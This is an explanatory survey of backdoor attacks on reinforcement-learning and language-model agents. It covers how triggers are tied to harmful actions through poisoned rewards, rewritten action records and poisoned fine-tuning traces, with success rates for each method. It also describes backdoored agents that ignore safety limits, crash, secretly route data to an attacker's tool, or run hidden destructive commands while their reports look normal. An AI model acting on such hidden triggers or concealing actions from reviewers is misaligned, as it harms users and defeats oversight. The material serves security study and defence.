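# Backdoors that corrupt the decisions of autonomous agents

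## What is a backdoor in an agent's decisions?

A backdoor in an AI system is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted. The system works normally until a particular signal, the trigger, appears, and then it does what the attacker wants. Early research on backdoors dealt with programs that label images or produce text, where the damage is a wrong label or a bad sentence. An agent is a program that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, so a backdoor in one can corrupt a purchase, a lane change, a command on someone's computer or the movement of a robot arm.

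In *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) built an online shopping agent deliberately trained to consider only one brand whenever a customer asks for sneakers. When a customer requests a certain size and colour, the agent still searches the shop, looks through the results and buys a pair. It completes every order, so no single order looks wrong. The pattern might be visible across a few hundred orders, or in the agent's search terms.

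The trigger here is the request for sneakers. The target behaviour is what the attacker wants the agent to do once the trigger appears, in this case buy the chosen brand. The search terms are part of the trajectory, the full record of the observations, reasoning steps, actions and results in one run.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces backdoor attacks to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers. Its inventors added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to connect the patch with that class and then assigned any image with the patch to it. A backdoor in an agent works the same way, with an action in place of the label.

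The same taxonomy lists "trojan" as a near-synonym and says the trigger must be rare in normal operation, because a common one would disrupt the system's ordinary work and make users suspicious. Yang and colleagues disagree for agents, arguing that the trigger can be an everyday phrase that ordinary customers use unknowingly, with the attacker profiting each time. The two positions probably describe different attackers. An attacker who wants to choose when a crash happens needs a rare trigger, but one who makes money from sales needs the trigger to come up often and accepts that testers will see the behaviour too, hoping they mistake it for a harmless preference.

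### Two kinds of agent

Reinforcement learning produces agents by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a state, which is a description of its surroundings such as a laser scan of a road junction. It chooses an action, the surroundings change, and a reward follows, a number by which the designer scores what happened. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule for choosing: it gives each possible action a probability in each state, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy:

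$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s\Big]$$

Training changes the network to raise this value, and the formula doesn't account for whether an action is sensible. If an attacker can make a dangerous action yield the highest value in certain states, the agent will learn to take that action in those states.

The other kind of agent has a large language model at its centre. A language model on its own turns text into more text and stops, and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) accordingly denies that it is an agent until other software supplies a memory, tools and a loop. The usual loop comes from a method called ReAct, in which the model produces a thought, then an action, then reads an observation, and starts again. Yang and colleagues treat the thought and the action of step $i$ as one unit, $ta_i$, and write the loop as a policy:

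$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\, ta_{<i},\, o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i)$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, $\theta$ is the model's weights (the numbers set in training), and $O$ is the environment that returns an observation $o_i$. The shopping agent generates a thought about which words to search for, runs the search, and receives a page of products as its observation. Each choice depends on everything that came before it, so one odd line on that page can affect all the later steps.

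The software around the model is called the harness. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) gives four conditions for a harness: it runs the loop, it offers tools for observing and changing an environment, it manages what enters the model's context, and it contains at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works whether or not the model obeys. In practice, the harness also holds the credentials and permissions. In *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoors in coding agents, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) point out that the harness often runs with the same privileges as the user. A malicious tool call in the correct format therefore runs just as a legitimate one would.

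### One agent, two policies

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes a backdoor as a conditional policy, which in compact form comes to this:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid z) = T(z)\,\pi_{\text{mal}}(a \mid z) + \big(1-T(z)\big)\,\pi_{\text{benign}}(a \mid z)$$

The action $a$ depends on $z$, which consists of the current input, the environment (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), the persistent memory or configuration, and the state of the harness. The trigger predicate $T$ is a yes-or-no test of $z$. The agent follows a malicious policy when $T$ equals 1 and a benign one when $T$ equals 0.

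If the backdoor is in the weights, training has spread the test $T$ over a very large set of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. Because $T$ depends on four things, a trigger need not be a strange word in the user's message. Matsuoka's list includes a combination of ordinary subject terms, a date, the content of a web page, the presence of a particular tool, and a situation that builds up over several turns of conversation. A tester who tries the model in a plain chat window never supplies most of these, so the results don't show whether the same model is safe in a different harness.

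Backdoors in reinforcement learning have the same structure. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) defines a backdoor in a two-player game as a pair of policies, one that plays to win in normal states and one that loses quickly in triggered states. The trigger can be a series of moves by the opponent. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes instant triggers, such as a 3×3-pixel patch in one corner of the screen, from sequential triggers, such as a set pattern of actions over four time steps. The formula covers both kinds of trigger if the state records whether the sequence has occurred.

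An action-level backdoor makes the agent take one particular action as soon as it sees the trigger, such as accelerating at a junction. A policy-level backdoor changes the agent's behaviour over many steps, as with the player that starts losing on purpose.

### Two aims at once

An attacker needs the agent to take the target action reliably when the trigger appears, and to do its ordinary task well enough to stay in service until then. The attacker has to achieve both in a single training run. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) expresses these goals as two quantities to minimise. The first is the error in triggered states. If the agent chooses from a short menu of actions, this is the probability that it does anything other than the target action. If the action is a steering angle or a motor speed, which will never match the target exactly, the error is the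 distance from the target. The second quantity is the gap in value, on the ordinary task, between the backdoored agent and an agent trained by the same method without the backdoor.

Experiments report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered runs or steps in which the target behaviour occurs, and clean performance, which is how well the backdoored agent does its ordinary task without the trigger. Syros and colleagues add a false-trigger rate, the probability of the target behaviour when no trigger is present. This rate has to be close to zero. At one per cent, an agent that handles a thousand ordinary tasks a day would misbehave about ten times a day for no visible reason, and someone would investigate.

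The two aims conflict. When Syros and colleagues backdoored coding agents, plain fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new examples) could not produce both a high attack success rate and undamaged coding ability, so they needed another stage of training to repair the damage. Their attacker also cannot change the model after its public release, and can choose neither the victim nor the harness.

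A third number, the poisoning rate, is the share of training data or training steps that the attacker has altered. Poisoning is harder to notice at lower rates. The rate depends on what it is a share of. The same fifty poisoned records made up 2.6 per cent of Yang and colleagues' whole training set and 12.5 per cent of its shopping portion, while Rathbun and colleagues count the proportion of states in which the trigger appears. Attack success rates also depend on what is counted. For an agent that chooses among translation tools, Yang and colleagues measure two different aspects of harm by counting the runs in which the agent calls the attacker's tool at least once and, separately, the runs in which it calls only that tool.

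### Where the corruption shows

A chatbot's backdoor can affect only its reply. An agent takes many steps before it replies, and an attacker can corrupt those steps without changing the reply. For example, a translation agent may have several suitable tools, and a backdoor can make it send every text to the one the attacker chose. The translation is still correct, but if the tool's owner keeps copies of the texts, a single call is enough for eavesdropping.

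Decision-level compromise corrupts the choices an agent makes on the way to a result, whether or not the result looks right. Output-level compromise is corruption visible in the final answer or result. Syros and colleagues describe both in coding agents. In one design, the malicious command destroys the files the task depends on, so the task stops and the user finds out. In another, the agent issues the malicious command alongside a legitimate search, finishes the job and reports only what the search found. A reviewer who read the report would approve it, because the evidence of the attack is in the agent's trajectory and not in the report.

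The attack on the shopping agent is hard to classify because the visibility of a corrupted decision depends a good deal on what an inspector can compare it with. Yang and colleagues class the attack as one on the final output, since the agent buys a different product. But each order looks normal on its own, and an inspector could find the fault only by comparing the order with a record of what an agent without the backdoor would have bought.

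### What a backdoor is not

An adversarial example, which is an input altered to make a model err when it is used, can cause the same bad action as a backdoor. It needs no tampering beforehand because the attacker looks for a weakness that training left by accident. With a backdoor, the attacker creates the weakness and chooses the trigger in advance. Trying the input on a clean copy of the agent helps to tell the two apart, since a backdoor's trigger would normally do nothing there, while adversarial inputs often work on other models too.

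In a prompt injection, the attacker puts malicious instructions in the agent's input, where they mix with instructions from a more trusted party. For instance, the agent might read a web page that contains commands addressed to it. A backdoored agent already contains the malicious instructions, and the input only triggers them.

Ordinary malware is code that the computer executes. Microsoft, in presenting its research on backdoor detection, explains that a language model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and that an attacker can tamper with either. Some model file formats allow arbitrary code to run when the file is loaded. Matsuoka considers this route easier for an attacker to make reliable than tampering with the weights, but also easier to detect with standard software-security tools. All of these attacks can look identical in the log of an agent's actions, but they leave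 different evidence and call for different remedies.

### Weights, memory and configuration

In a narrow sense, only altered weights count as a backdoor, because Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as interference during training. That definition fits agents awkwardly, since a rule of the form "when you see this, do that" can also be stored outside the model. It can be in memory, for example as a saved note, a document in a database the agent consults, or a record of a past success that the agent imitates. It can also be in configuration, such as startup instructions, tool descriptions or plugins. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) applies the term "backdoor" to planning, memory and tools. Matsuoka accepts "contextual backdoor" and "harness-level backdoor" for rules that are concealed, persistent and conditional, as long as the writer always says where the rule is stored.

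How to remove the rule depends on where it is stored. A backdoor in the weights is present in every copy of the model, remains after the user clears the conversation and may survive further training. The only certain way to remove it is to replace the model with one known to be good. A rule in memory lasts as long as the memory store, even if the model is replaced, because the new model reads the same memory. A rule in configuration can return at every restart, and a shared update channel can deliver it to many agents at once. A malicious example that lasts for only one conversation is an injection, but it becomes a backdoor if the agent saves it for later sessions.

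None of these rules can make an agent do more than its harness permits. A poisoned model with no tools or network access can write misleading text but cannot send a file anywhere.

### Who could plant one

Whoever trains the agent has the most freedom, because they control the data, the method and the tests. A data supplier has less, but Yang and colleagues count the creator of an agent's training records among the possible attackers. Developers who collect text from the open web also take in material from many strangers. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy expired web domains that a published dataset still links to and put new content there. In reinforcement learning, the supplier may provide a simulator instead of a dataset. Rathbun and colleagues study a developer who releases a tampered simulator and never sees the rewards of the agents that people train in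 it.

A publisher of fine-tuned models can take a well-known open model, train a backdoor into it and offer the result as an improvement. Syros and colleagues found that their poisoned models could beat the clean original on standard tests, which gives people a reason to download them. Someone with access to stored weights may be able to add a backdoor without taking part in the original training. Matsuoka mentions direct edits to a model, merges of several models, compression to a smaller format and compromised download services. These changes happen after the developer's safety tests, so the tests don't cover the version that people run.

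Even more people can plant a rule through memory or configuration, including plugin authors and anyone whose documents the agent stores. Someone other than the person who planted the rule can also use it, because a trigger can leak or a stranger can discover it. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to early August 2026 and found no case of the full sequence from a dormant rule to destruction across many agents, though researchers have demonstrated its parts separately.

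## How does training tie a trigger to an action in a reinforcement-learning agent?

An attacker can poison a set of labelled images by changing the labels. A reinforcement-learning agent has no labels, so the attacker has to work with its observations, actions and rewards instead. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the earliest attacks of this kind, on agents that learn to play Atari video games.

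### A fixed reward for the target action

At regular intervals during training, TrojDRL puts a small patch of pixels in the corner of the screen the agent sees. The attack then replaces the game's reward with +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it does anything else.

The penalty matters as much as the payment. Kiourti and colleagues' agents have two networks, one that chooses actions and one that estimates the value of each state. Training makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage:

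$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions it might take there, weighted by how likely it is to take each one. The advantage of an action is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. If every action in a triggered state earned a reward of +1, the agent would learn that triggered states have high value, but it would have no reason to prefer the target action. Penalizing the other actions lowers the average and gives the target action a positive advantage. For example, suppose the target action earns +1, every other action earns −1, and future rewards are the same whichever action the agent takes. If it takes the target action half of the time, the average immediate reward is 0, so the target action has an advantage of +1 and every other action has an advantage of −1.

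Kiourti and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker. The weak attacker supplies only a tampered environment. It controls the agent's observations and rewards, but must wait for the agent to try the target action by itself. The strong attacker, such as a company that trains agents for clients, can also override the agent's choices. It forces the target action in half of the triggered states and another action in the rest, so the agent gets many examples of both.

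Both the strong and the weak attacker succeeded. In six games, the backdoored agents took the target action 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the patch was on the screen. Poisoning 0.025 per cent of the training states (20,000 of 80 million) could be enough. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, an ordinary agent survived an average of 723 steps with the patch showing before it lost a life. The backdoored agents survived 24 steps with the strong attacker and 26 with the weak one. Without the patch they lasted 660 and 621 steps, about as long as the ordinary agent's 613. A variant of the attack that gave a reward of +1 for random actions in triggered states was just as destructive, with the agent surviving 20 steps.

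### Why a fixed reward can fail

Atari games are easy targets. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved in *SleeperNets* that fixed rewards from an attacker cannot work on every task, because the attacker changes the reward for a single step while the agent also counts the rewards that follow.

Take a discount factor of 0.9 and an agent in a triggered state. The target action pays 1 and ends the episode. Another action pays −1, which is the attacker's penalty, but leads to a place that pays 1 per step for ever. That stream of future rewards is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which comes to 9:

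$$Q(\text{target})=1,\qquad Q(\text{other})=-1+\frac{0.9}{1-0.9}=-1+9=8$$

In this task, the agent learns to accept the penalty and the backdoor fails whenever the discount factor is above two thirds.

The attacker could use a larger reward. If the target action earns $c$ and the other action earns $-c$, the target action is worth more here once $c$ exceeds 4.5. But at a discount factor of 0.99, $c$ has to exceed 49.5, so an attacker who doesn't know the task well can't tell in advance how large a reward is enough. A larger reward doesn't help if the later states also contain the trigger and the agent collects $c$ in each of them, because the other action is then worth $8c$ and the target action only $c$. Rathbun and colleagues show that for any fixed reward and any poisoning rate, there is some task on which the target action is worth less than another action.

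Fixed rewards from the attacker can also make the agent worse at its ordinary task. The same paper describes a task with a short route and a long route to a finish, where reaching the finish gives the same reward as the attacker's bonus. The trigger appears at random in a share $\beta$ of states. The long route passes through one more state than the short one, which adds one more chance of a bonus, so the agent learns to prefer it whenever $\gamma+\beta$ is greater than 1. At a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a poisoning rate just above one per cent is enough. The agent then takes the long route even when no trigger is present, which may make its developer suspicious.

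### A reward that cancels the future

SleeperNets replaces the fixed payment with one that depends on where the action leads. In a triggered state the agent receives

$$r'=\mathbb{1}[a=a_{\text{target}}]-\gamma V(s')$$

The first term is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. The second term subtracts the discounted value of the next state, $s'$. When the agent calculates an action's value, it adds that same discounted value back, so the two cancel, leaving only the 1 or 0.

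In the example, the other action leads to a state worth 10, or 9 after discounting. SleeperNets therefore gives that action a reward of −9, which brings its total to 0. The target action ends the episode, so it has no future value to subtract.

| Reward rule | Action | Reward now | Discounted future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Target | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed | Other | −1 | 9 | 8 |
| SleeperNets | Target | 1 | 0 | 1 |
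| SleeperNets | Other | −9 | 9 | 0 |

This distorts the value of the step before the trigger, because a triggered state is now worth at most 1, however valuable the same state is without the trigger. An agent that sometimes meets the trigger after a good move would learn to undervalue that move and would perform worse in ordinary play. SleeperNets therefore also corrects the reward for the step just before the trigger, subtracting the discounted value of the triggered state and adding the discounted value of its clean version. If the clean state is worth 10, the triggered state is worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.9, the correction adds 0.9 × (10 − 1) = 8.1 to the reward, which is exactly the value that would have been lost to the trigger.

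With both corrections, every clean state has the same value as in the original task. In the proof, any difference in value at one state must equal the discounted average of the differences at the states that follow, so the largest difference can be no bigger than $\gamma$ times itself. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, the difference must be zero.

Two theorems follow from this construction. A policy is optimal in the triggered states of the altered task if and only if it always takes the target action there, and it is optimal in the clean states of the altered task if and only if it is optimal in those states in the original task. The attacker's two aims therefore no longer conflict, and an agent that learned perfectly would achieve both.

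The theorems require that the trigger never occurs naturally in the task, that each triggered observation corresponds to exactly one clean observation, and that the attacker knows the true value of each state under the agent's current policy. Their guarantee applies to the best policy, which real training only approaches. Rathbun and colleagues report that the attack can still work if the trigger occasionally occurs by chance. To estimate state values, the attacker waits until an episode ends and adds up the discounted rewards that followed each step. TrojDRL can't do this because it sets the reward during the episode, before the later rewards are known.

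### Six environments, and what the attacker needs

Rathbun and colleagues compared SleeperNets with TrojDRL-W, the version for the weak attacker, and with BadRL-M, their modified version of an attack called BadRL that Cui and colleagues published in 2023. BadRL keeps the fixed rewards but poisons the states where the target action would do the most harm. It finds these states by first training a separate network on the victim's task, which requires full access to that task. BadRL can also optimise the trigger's appearance if it has access to the victim's network, but Rathbun and colleagues left this out of BadRL-M because any of the attacks could add it.

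The table gives the attack success rate, then the agent's ordinary return as a percentage of what an agent without a backdoor earns, capped at 100. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Environment | Target action | SleeperNets | TrojDRL-W | BadRL-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | Merge right | 100 / 99.0 | 57.2 / 91.4 | 0.2 / 100 |
| Safety Car | Accelerate | 100 / 96.5 | 86.7 / 81.3 | 70.6 / 83.6 |
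| Bitcoin trading | Bet everything on a fall | 100 / 100 | 97.5 / 100 | 38.8 / 100 |
| Car Racing | Turn right | 100 / 97.0 | 73.0 / 26.6 | 44.1 / 98.1 |
| Breakout | Move right | 100 / 100 | 99.8 / 97.7 | 99.3 / 84.4 |
| Q*bert | Move right | 100 / 100 | 98.4 / 100 | 47.2 / 100 |

The results mostly fit the theory. In Breakout, a wrong move is usually harmless, and all three attacks succeed. In the trading task, the agent can reverse a bad bet the next day. In Highway Merge, the car has to move left to make room for a vehicle joining the road, and a badly timed move to the right can cause a collision. The target action there greatly reduces the agent's future reward, and the attacks that use fixed rewards do worst.

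The evidence that the subtraction itself makes the attack more successful is strong in Car Racing, where the success rate was 22 per cent without it and 100 per cent with it. The evidence is weaker in Highway Merge. The 100 per cent success rate there seems to come from runs with very large rewards and no subtraction, so it is probably due to the second correction and to editing after the episode. With smaller rewards, the subtraction raised success from 83.5 to 99.3 per cent. SleeperNets also had one more setting to tune than the competing attacks.

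These rates come from adding the trigger to every observation of a clean episode and recording how likely the agent is to take the target action each time. They do not reflect what would happen after the agent took that action.

The attacker has to get into the computer that trains the agent, read its finished episodes and change them before the learning algorithm uses them. TrojDRL requires the same access. Once the backdoor was working, Rathbun and colleagues poisoned data only when its success rate dipped below 100 per cent, and their overall poisoning rate fell to 0.001 per cent in Breakout and 0.0006 per cent in the trading task. The attack doesn't limit how large the altered rewards can become, so a developer who looks for unusual rewards may find them.

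### Staying within the normal range of rewards

In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) found that TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5 in Q*bert, where natural rewards lie between 0 and 1. A simple rule that flags any reward outside the natural range would catch both attacks in such cases without false alarms. Many training programs also routinely clip rewards to a fixed interval, which prevents the attacker from using such large rewards even if nobody suspects an attack.

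With rewards clipped to between 0 and 1, the attack in the worked example fails again, because the target action is worth 1 and the other action is worth 0 + 9 = 9. The strong version of TrojDRL forces the agent to take the target action during training, but the attack still fails because this changes how often the agent tries the action without improving the action's consequences.

The Q-Incept attack alters the record of what the agent did. After an episode, it selects steps where the agent chose well, adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces the stored action with the target action. The altered record then links the trigger and the target action to a good outcome that a different action produced. In the example, the target action is credited with the 9 plus a bonus of 1, so it is worth 10, compared with 9 for the action the agent actually took. Q-Incept also adds the trigger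 to steps where some other action turned out badly, which makes the alternatives to the target action look worse.

Rathbun and colleagues prove the same two guarantees as before, but with every reward inside the natural range. The proof assumes that the attacker can identify the best action in every state. In practice, the attacker trains a separate network on the agent's own records to estimate that action.

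With all attacks under the same limit on rewards, Q-Incept reached 100 per cent success in five of seven environments. In CAGE-2, a simulation of computer-network defence, it reached 93.2 per cent, against 0.06 per cent for SleeperNets. In Highway Merge, with a tenth of all training steps poisoned, it reached 61.6 per cent, though results varied a lot between runs, and SleeperNets reached 1.5 per cent. When the researchers switched off only the rewriting of actions, success in CAGE-2 stayed below 5 per cent.

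The collapse of SleeperNets in Highway Merge suggests that its earlier 100 per cent success rate depended on large rewards from the attacker. Those runs used rewards of 30 and 40, while an entire episode earns about 15 in the later experiments. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that the task itself is hard to poison. All its rewards are positive, so the attacker has no penalties to use, and a crash ends the episode at once. Developers may therefore be able to design tasks that make backdoors harder to plant, although a success rate of 61.6 per cent is still far too high for a car.

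### An opponent's movements as the trigger

In the experiments described so far, the attacker triggers the backdoor by altering the agent's input, for instance by changing pixels. On a real road, an attacker can't edit another car's camera feed but can drive in front of the camera. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) built a backdoor for this situation in *BACKDOORL*. Their victim agents control simulated bodies in two-player games, and the trigger is an action by the opponent, which in the main experiments is standing still for a moment.

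The backdoor is policy-level because the victim keeps playing to lose after the trigger appears. The attacker is the developer who trains the victim and hands it over, and starts by training another agent to lose as fast as possible. Standing still often loses slowly and can even block the opponent's path, so Wang and colleagues reversed the game's reward, subtracted a small amount for every step, and used ordinary reinforcement learning to find a faster way to lose. In one game, the resulting agent lost after 54 steps on average, compared with 110 for an agent that did nothing.

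Speed matters because the victim has to remember the trigger after it disappears. The researchers used an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which carries information from one step to the next, but its memory fades and lasts for hundreds of steps at most.

Next they wrote a simple program that plays to win until it sees the trigger and plays to lose afterwards. The switch would be obvious to anyone who read the code, so they recorded the program playing many games and trained an LSTM to copy its moves (behavioural cloning). The recordings leave out the variable that stores whether the program has seen the trigger, so the network has to learn to recognise the trigger from the opponent's movements. Unlike in TrojDRL, the network learns the link between trigger and behaviour by imitation, without any reward at this stage.

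The games were Run to Goal (one version for four-legged bodies and one for human-shaped bodies), You Shall Not Pass (one player tries to run past another), and Sumo. The trigger cut the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. In You Shall Not Pass, for example, the rate fell from 49.9 to 17.0 per cent.

The largest drop in wins, from 47 to 10 per cent in Run to Goal with human-shaped bodies, is a little misleading because the opponent did not win more often. The victim's losses also fell, from 52 to 21 per cent, and 69 per cent of the games ended in a tie. In Sumo, the victim performed worse than an ordinary agent even without the trigger, winning 28 per cent of games compared with 35.5 per cent.

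The attack also needs a lot of poisoned data. In the four-legged version of Run to Goal, the victim still won 44 per cent of triggered games when 10 per cent of its training games contained the trigger, and 26 per cent when the share was 40 per cent. That much poisoned data would be hard to hide from a client who could see the training data, but here the client receives only the finished agent. Wang and colleagues found that further training on ordinary games weakened the backdoor in three of the four games but did not remove it in any of them.

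### One action or a whole course of behaviour

TrojDRL and its successors plant action-level backdoors, while BACKDOORL plants a policy-level one. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. A policy-level backdoor might send the car to a hospital when its passenger wants to go to a school, by whatever route the car picks. An action-level backdoor might make the car turn sharply at a moment the attacker chooses.

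They consider the action-level kind more dangerous. It is precise, it works in agents without memory, and the attacker can usually plant it by editing training records without running the training. An attacker who wants to send the car to a supermarket instead would have to retrain a policy-level backdoor, but could reuse an action-level one by triggering the necessary turns in order.

The comparison gives less attention to a drawback of that flexibility, which is that the attacker must be present to show the trigger repeatedly and must know which action will do damage at each moment. BACKDOORL's opponent needs to stand still only once. Ma and colleagues kept their action-level backdoor active throughout the episode when they demonstrated the harm it can do. An agent that normally balanced a pole for 495 steps dropped it after about 10. A simulated moon lander, which normally landed with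 an average score of 238, crashed every time and averaged −859, far worse than an agent that acted at random. A single trigger would presumably do much less harm in any task that gives the agent time to recover.

The same paper tests fixed rewards more widely than SleeperNets does. Ma and colleagues designed 38 backdoors for six simple control tasks and applied TrojDRL's rule with rewards of various sizes. No single size worked for all the backdoors. Larger rewards made the backdoor more reliable but worsened the agent's ordinary performance.

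During training, UNIDOOR adjusts the reward the agent gets for taking the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears. It waits until the agent has begun to learn its ordinary task, because a backdoor is usually easier to learn and could keep the agent from learning the task. It then tracks how well the agent performs the task and how often the trigger produces the chosen action. It raises the reward if the backdoor lags behind and lowers it if task performance deteriorates, narrowing the range of possible rewards until one value is left.

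Ma and colleagues tested this on single backdoors in 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm. They scored clean performance on a scale where 100 per cent roughly matches a well-trained agent.

| Reward rule | Attack success rate | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|
| UNIDOOR | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| TrojDRL | 57.6% | 90.8% |
| BadRL | 29.8% | 98.4% |

The comparison replaces only the reward rule in each attack and leaves out SleeperNets, so it can't show whether adjusting the reward by trial and error is better than calculating it from the value of the next state.

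UNIDOOR also handles actions that are amounts, such as the force a motor applies. An exploring agent will almost never hit one exact amount by chance and collect the reward for it, so UNIDOOR overwrites some of the stored actions with values close to the target. Without this step, the success rate in simulated robots fell from 88.8 to 42.1 per cent. Agents that are already trained are harder to corrupt. The average success rate for single backdoors in such agents was 74.5 per cent over six tasks, and only 33 per cent for a two-legged walking robot.

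### Agents with a safety limit

Some developers give an agent a second signal to keep it out of trouble. In safe reinforcement learning, a step can have a cost as well as a reward, for example when a robot enters a hazardous area. The agent has to earn as much reward as it can while its expected total cost stays below a limit $\kappa$:

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi\le\kappa$$

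$V_r$ is the expected total reward and $V_c$ is the expected total cost. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker who runs the training can make an agent stay within its cost limit until a trigger appears and ignore the limit afterwards.

The attacker first trains two agents without backdoors. One chases reward and pays no attention to cost, and the other stays within the limit. A third agent then learns to copy the reckless one in triggered states and the careful one everywhere else. The name PNAct refers to positive and negative action samples, because in every state this third agent gets one action to copy and one to avoid:

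$$L=\lambda\,J\big(\pi(s),a_{\text{copy}}\big)-(1-\lambda)\,J\big(\pi(s),a_{\text{avoid}}\big)$$

$J$ measures how far the agent's action is from the sample, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Training reduces $L$, which moves the agent towards one action and away from the other. As in BACKDOORL, the attacker does not need to falsify rewards.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car, a simple point-shaped robot and a four-legged robot. Each had to reach a goal in an area with eight hazards and five vases, with a cost limit of 25. The trigger is a particular arrangement of the vases, so an attacker would only have to move objects, not tamper with the robot's input. In one set of runs with the point-shaped robot, the trigger raised the average cost from 22.9 to 55.2 and the average reward from 21.0 to 24.3.

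When the trigger appears, a PNAct victim earns more reward because it no longer gives up some reward to avoid hazards. TrojDRL's victims score badly once the patch appears, which might alert an operator. An operator who watched only a PNAct victim's score would see it improve while the robot drove through hazards.

Guo and colleagues count an attack as successful if the trigger raises the average cost above the limit without lowering the reward, and the cost stays within the limit when there is no trigger. By that standard, 40 of their 45 combinations of robot, training method and poisoning rate succeeded, though some only narrowly. In one of these, the four-legged robot's cost with the trigger averaged 25.5 over 100 episodes, with a standard deviation of about 25, so its behaviour was hard to distinguish from behaviour at the limit.

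All five failures came at the lowest poisoning rates in that set, when about one training episode in 20 or 25 contained the trigger. Guo and colleagues explain that at these rates the careful examples dominate, and the agent becomes cautious even in triggered states. PNAct thus needs far more poisoned training than TrojDRL or SleeperNets. That is a small obstacle for an attacker who does all the training and delivers only the finished model.

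## How does a trigger change what a language-model agent does?

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language-model agent without touching any rewards. Developers often turn a language model into an agent by fine-tuning it on written records of successful runs, and the model learns to reproduce the thoughts and actions in them. If some records show an agent meeting the trigger and then doing what the attacker wants, the model learns that as well. BACKDOORL's victims learned from recorded games in much the same way. Yang and colleagues write the attacker's goal as

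$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{D^*}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_\theta\big(ta_i^*\mid q^*,\,ta_{<i}^*,\,o_{<i}^*\big)\Big]$$

$D^*$ is the set of poisoned records, and an asterisk marks anything that comes from one. Training raises the product, which is the probability that the model would write every thought and action in a poisoned record, given the request and what the environment had returned before each step. The attacker can rewrite the thoughts and actions at any step, and the choice of step determines where the agent will later depart from its normal behavior.

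### Three forms of backdoor

Yang and colleagues distinguish three forms of attack. In a query attack, the user's request contains the trigger. In an observation attack, the trigger comes from the environment, such as a page of search results. A thought attack changes the steps the agent takes to reach an answer but leaves the answer correct.

The agent that considers only one brand of sneakers illustrates the query attack. For the observation attack, Yang and colleagues trained another agent to buy that brand whenever it appears in an ordinary search. The table shows how these two agents and one without a backdoor handle the same order.

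| Step | No backdoor | Trigger in the request | Trigger in the search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Sneakers, with size and colour | The same | The same |
| First search | Size and colour | Size, colour and the brand | Size and colour |
| Results | Several brands | The attacker's brand | Several brands, including the attacker's |
| Purchase | Best match | Best match within the brand | The attacker's brand, even if another pair fits better |

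When the trigger is in the user's request, the agent's first thought is already about finding the brand the attacker favors, and its later steps follow from that search. If the trigger is in the search results instead, the agent behaves normally until they arrive. A trigger in the request can also take effect late. Yang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to delete one file. The agent opens the right directory and lists its contents as usual, and only then generates the thought that it needs to delete everything there.

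In one example of a thought attack, a translation agent always picks the attacker's tool. Its run differs from a clean one only when it chooses among three suitable tools, and looks normal again once the translation comes back.

### Up to fifty poisoned records

For the shopping attacks, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-Chat, an open model with seven billion weights, on agent records covering six tasks. About 350 of the records came from WebShop, a simulated online shop. GPT-4 generated the poisoned records by carrying out shopping requests with the attacker's aim added to its instructions. They then tested each agent on 100 new requests for sneakers. The table gives the attack success rates as percentages.

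| Poisoned records | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the request | 0 | 37 | 51 | 73 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Trigger in the search results | 9 | 17 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 78 | 78 |

The 9 per cent in the second row comes from an agent without a backdoor, which sometimes buys the brand because it is a reasonable choice. The fifty poisoned records therefore added about 69 percentage points.

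Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent has more trouble noticing and responding to a trigger in an observation than in a request, but they don't explain why. One plausible reason is that a request is only a sentence or two, while a trigger in a page of results is one product name among many. Another is that the agent has to break off a normal comparison of products halfway through.

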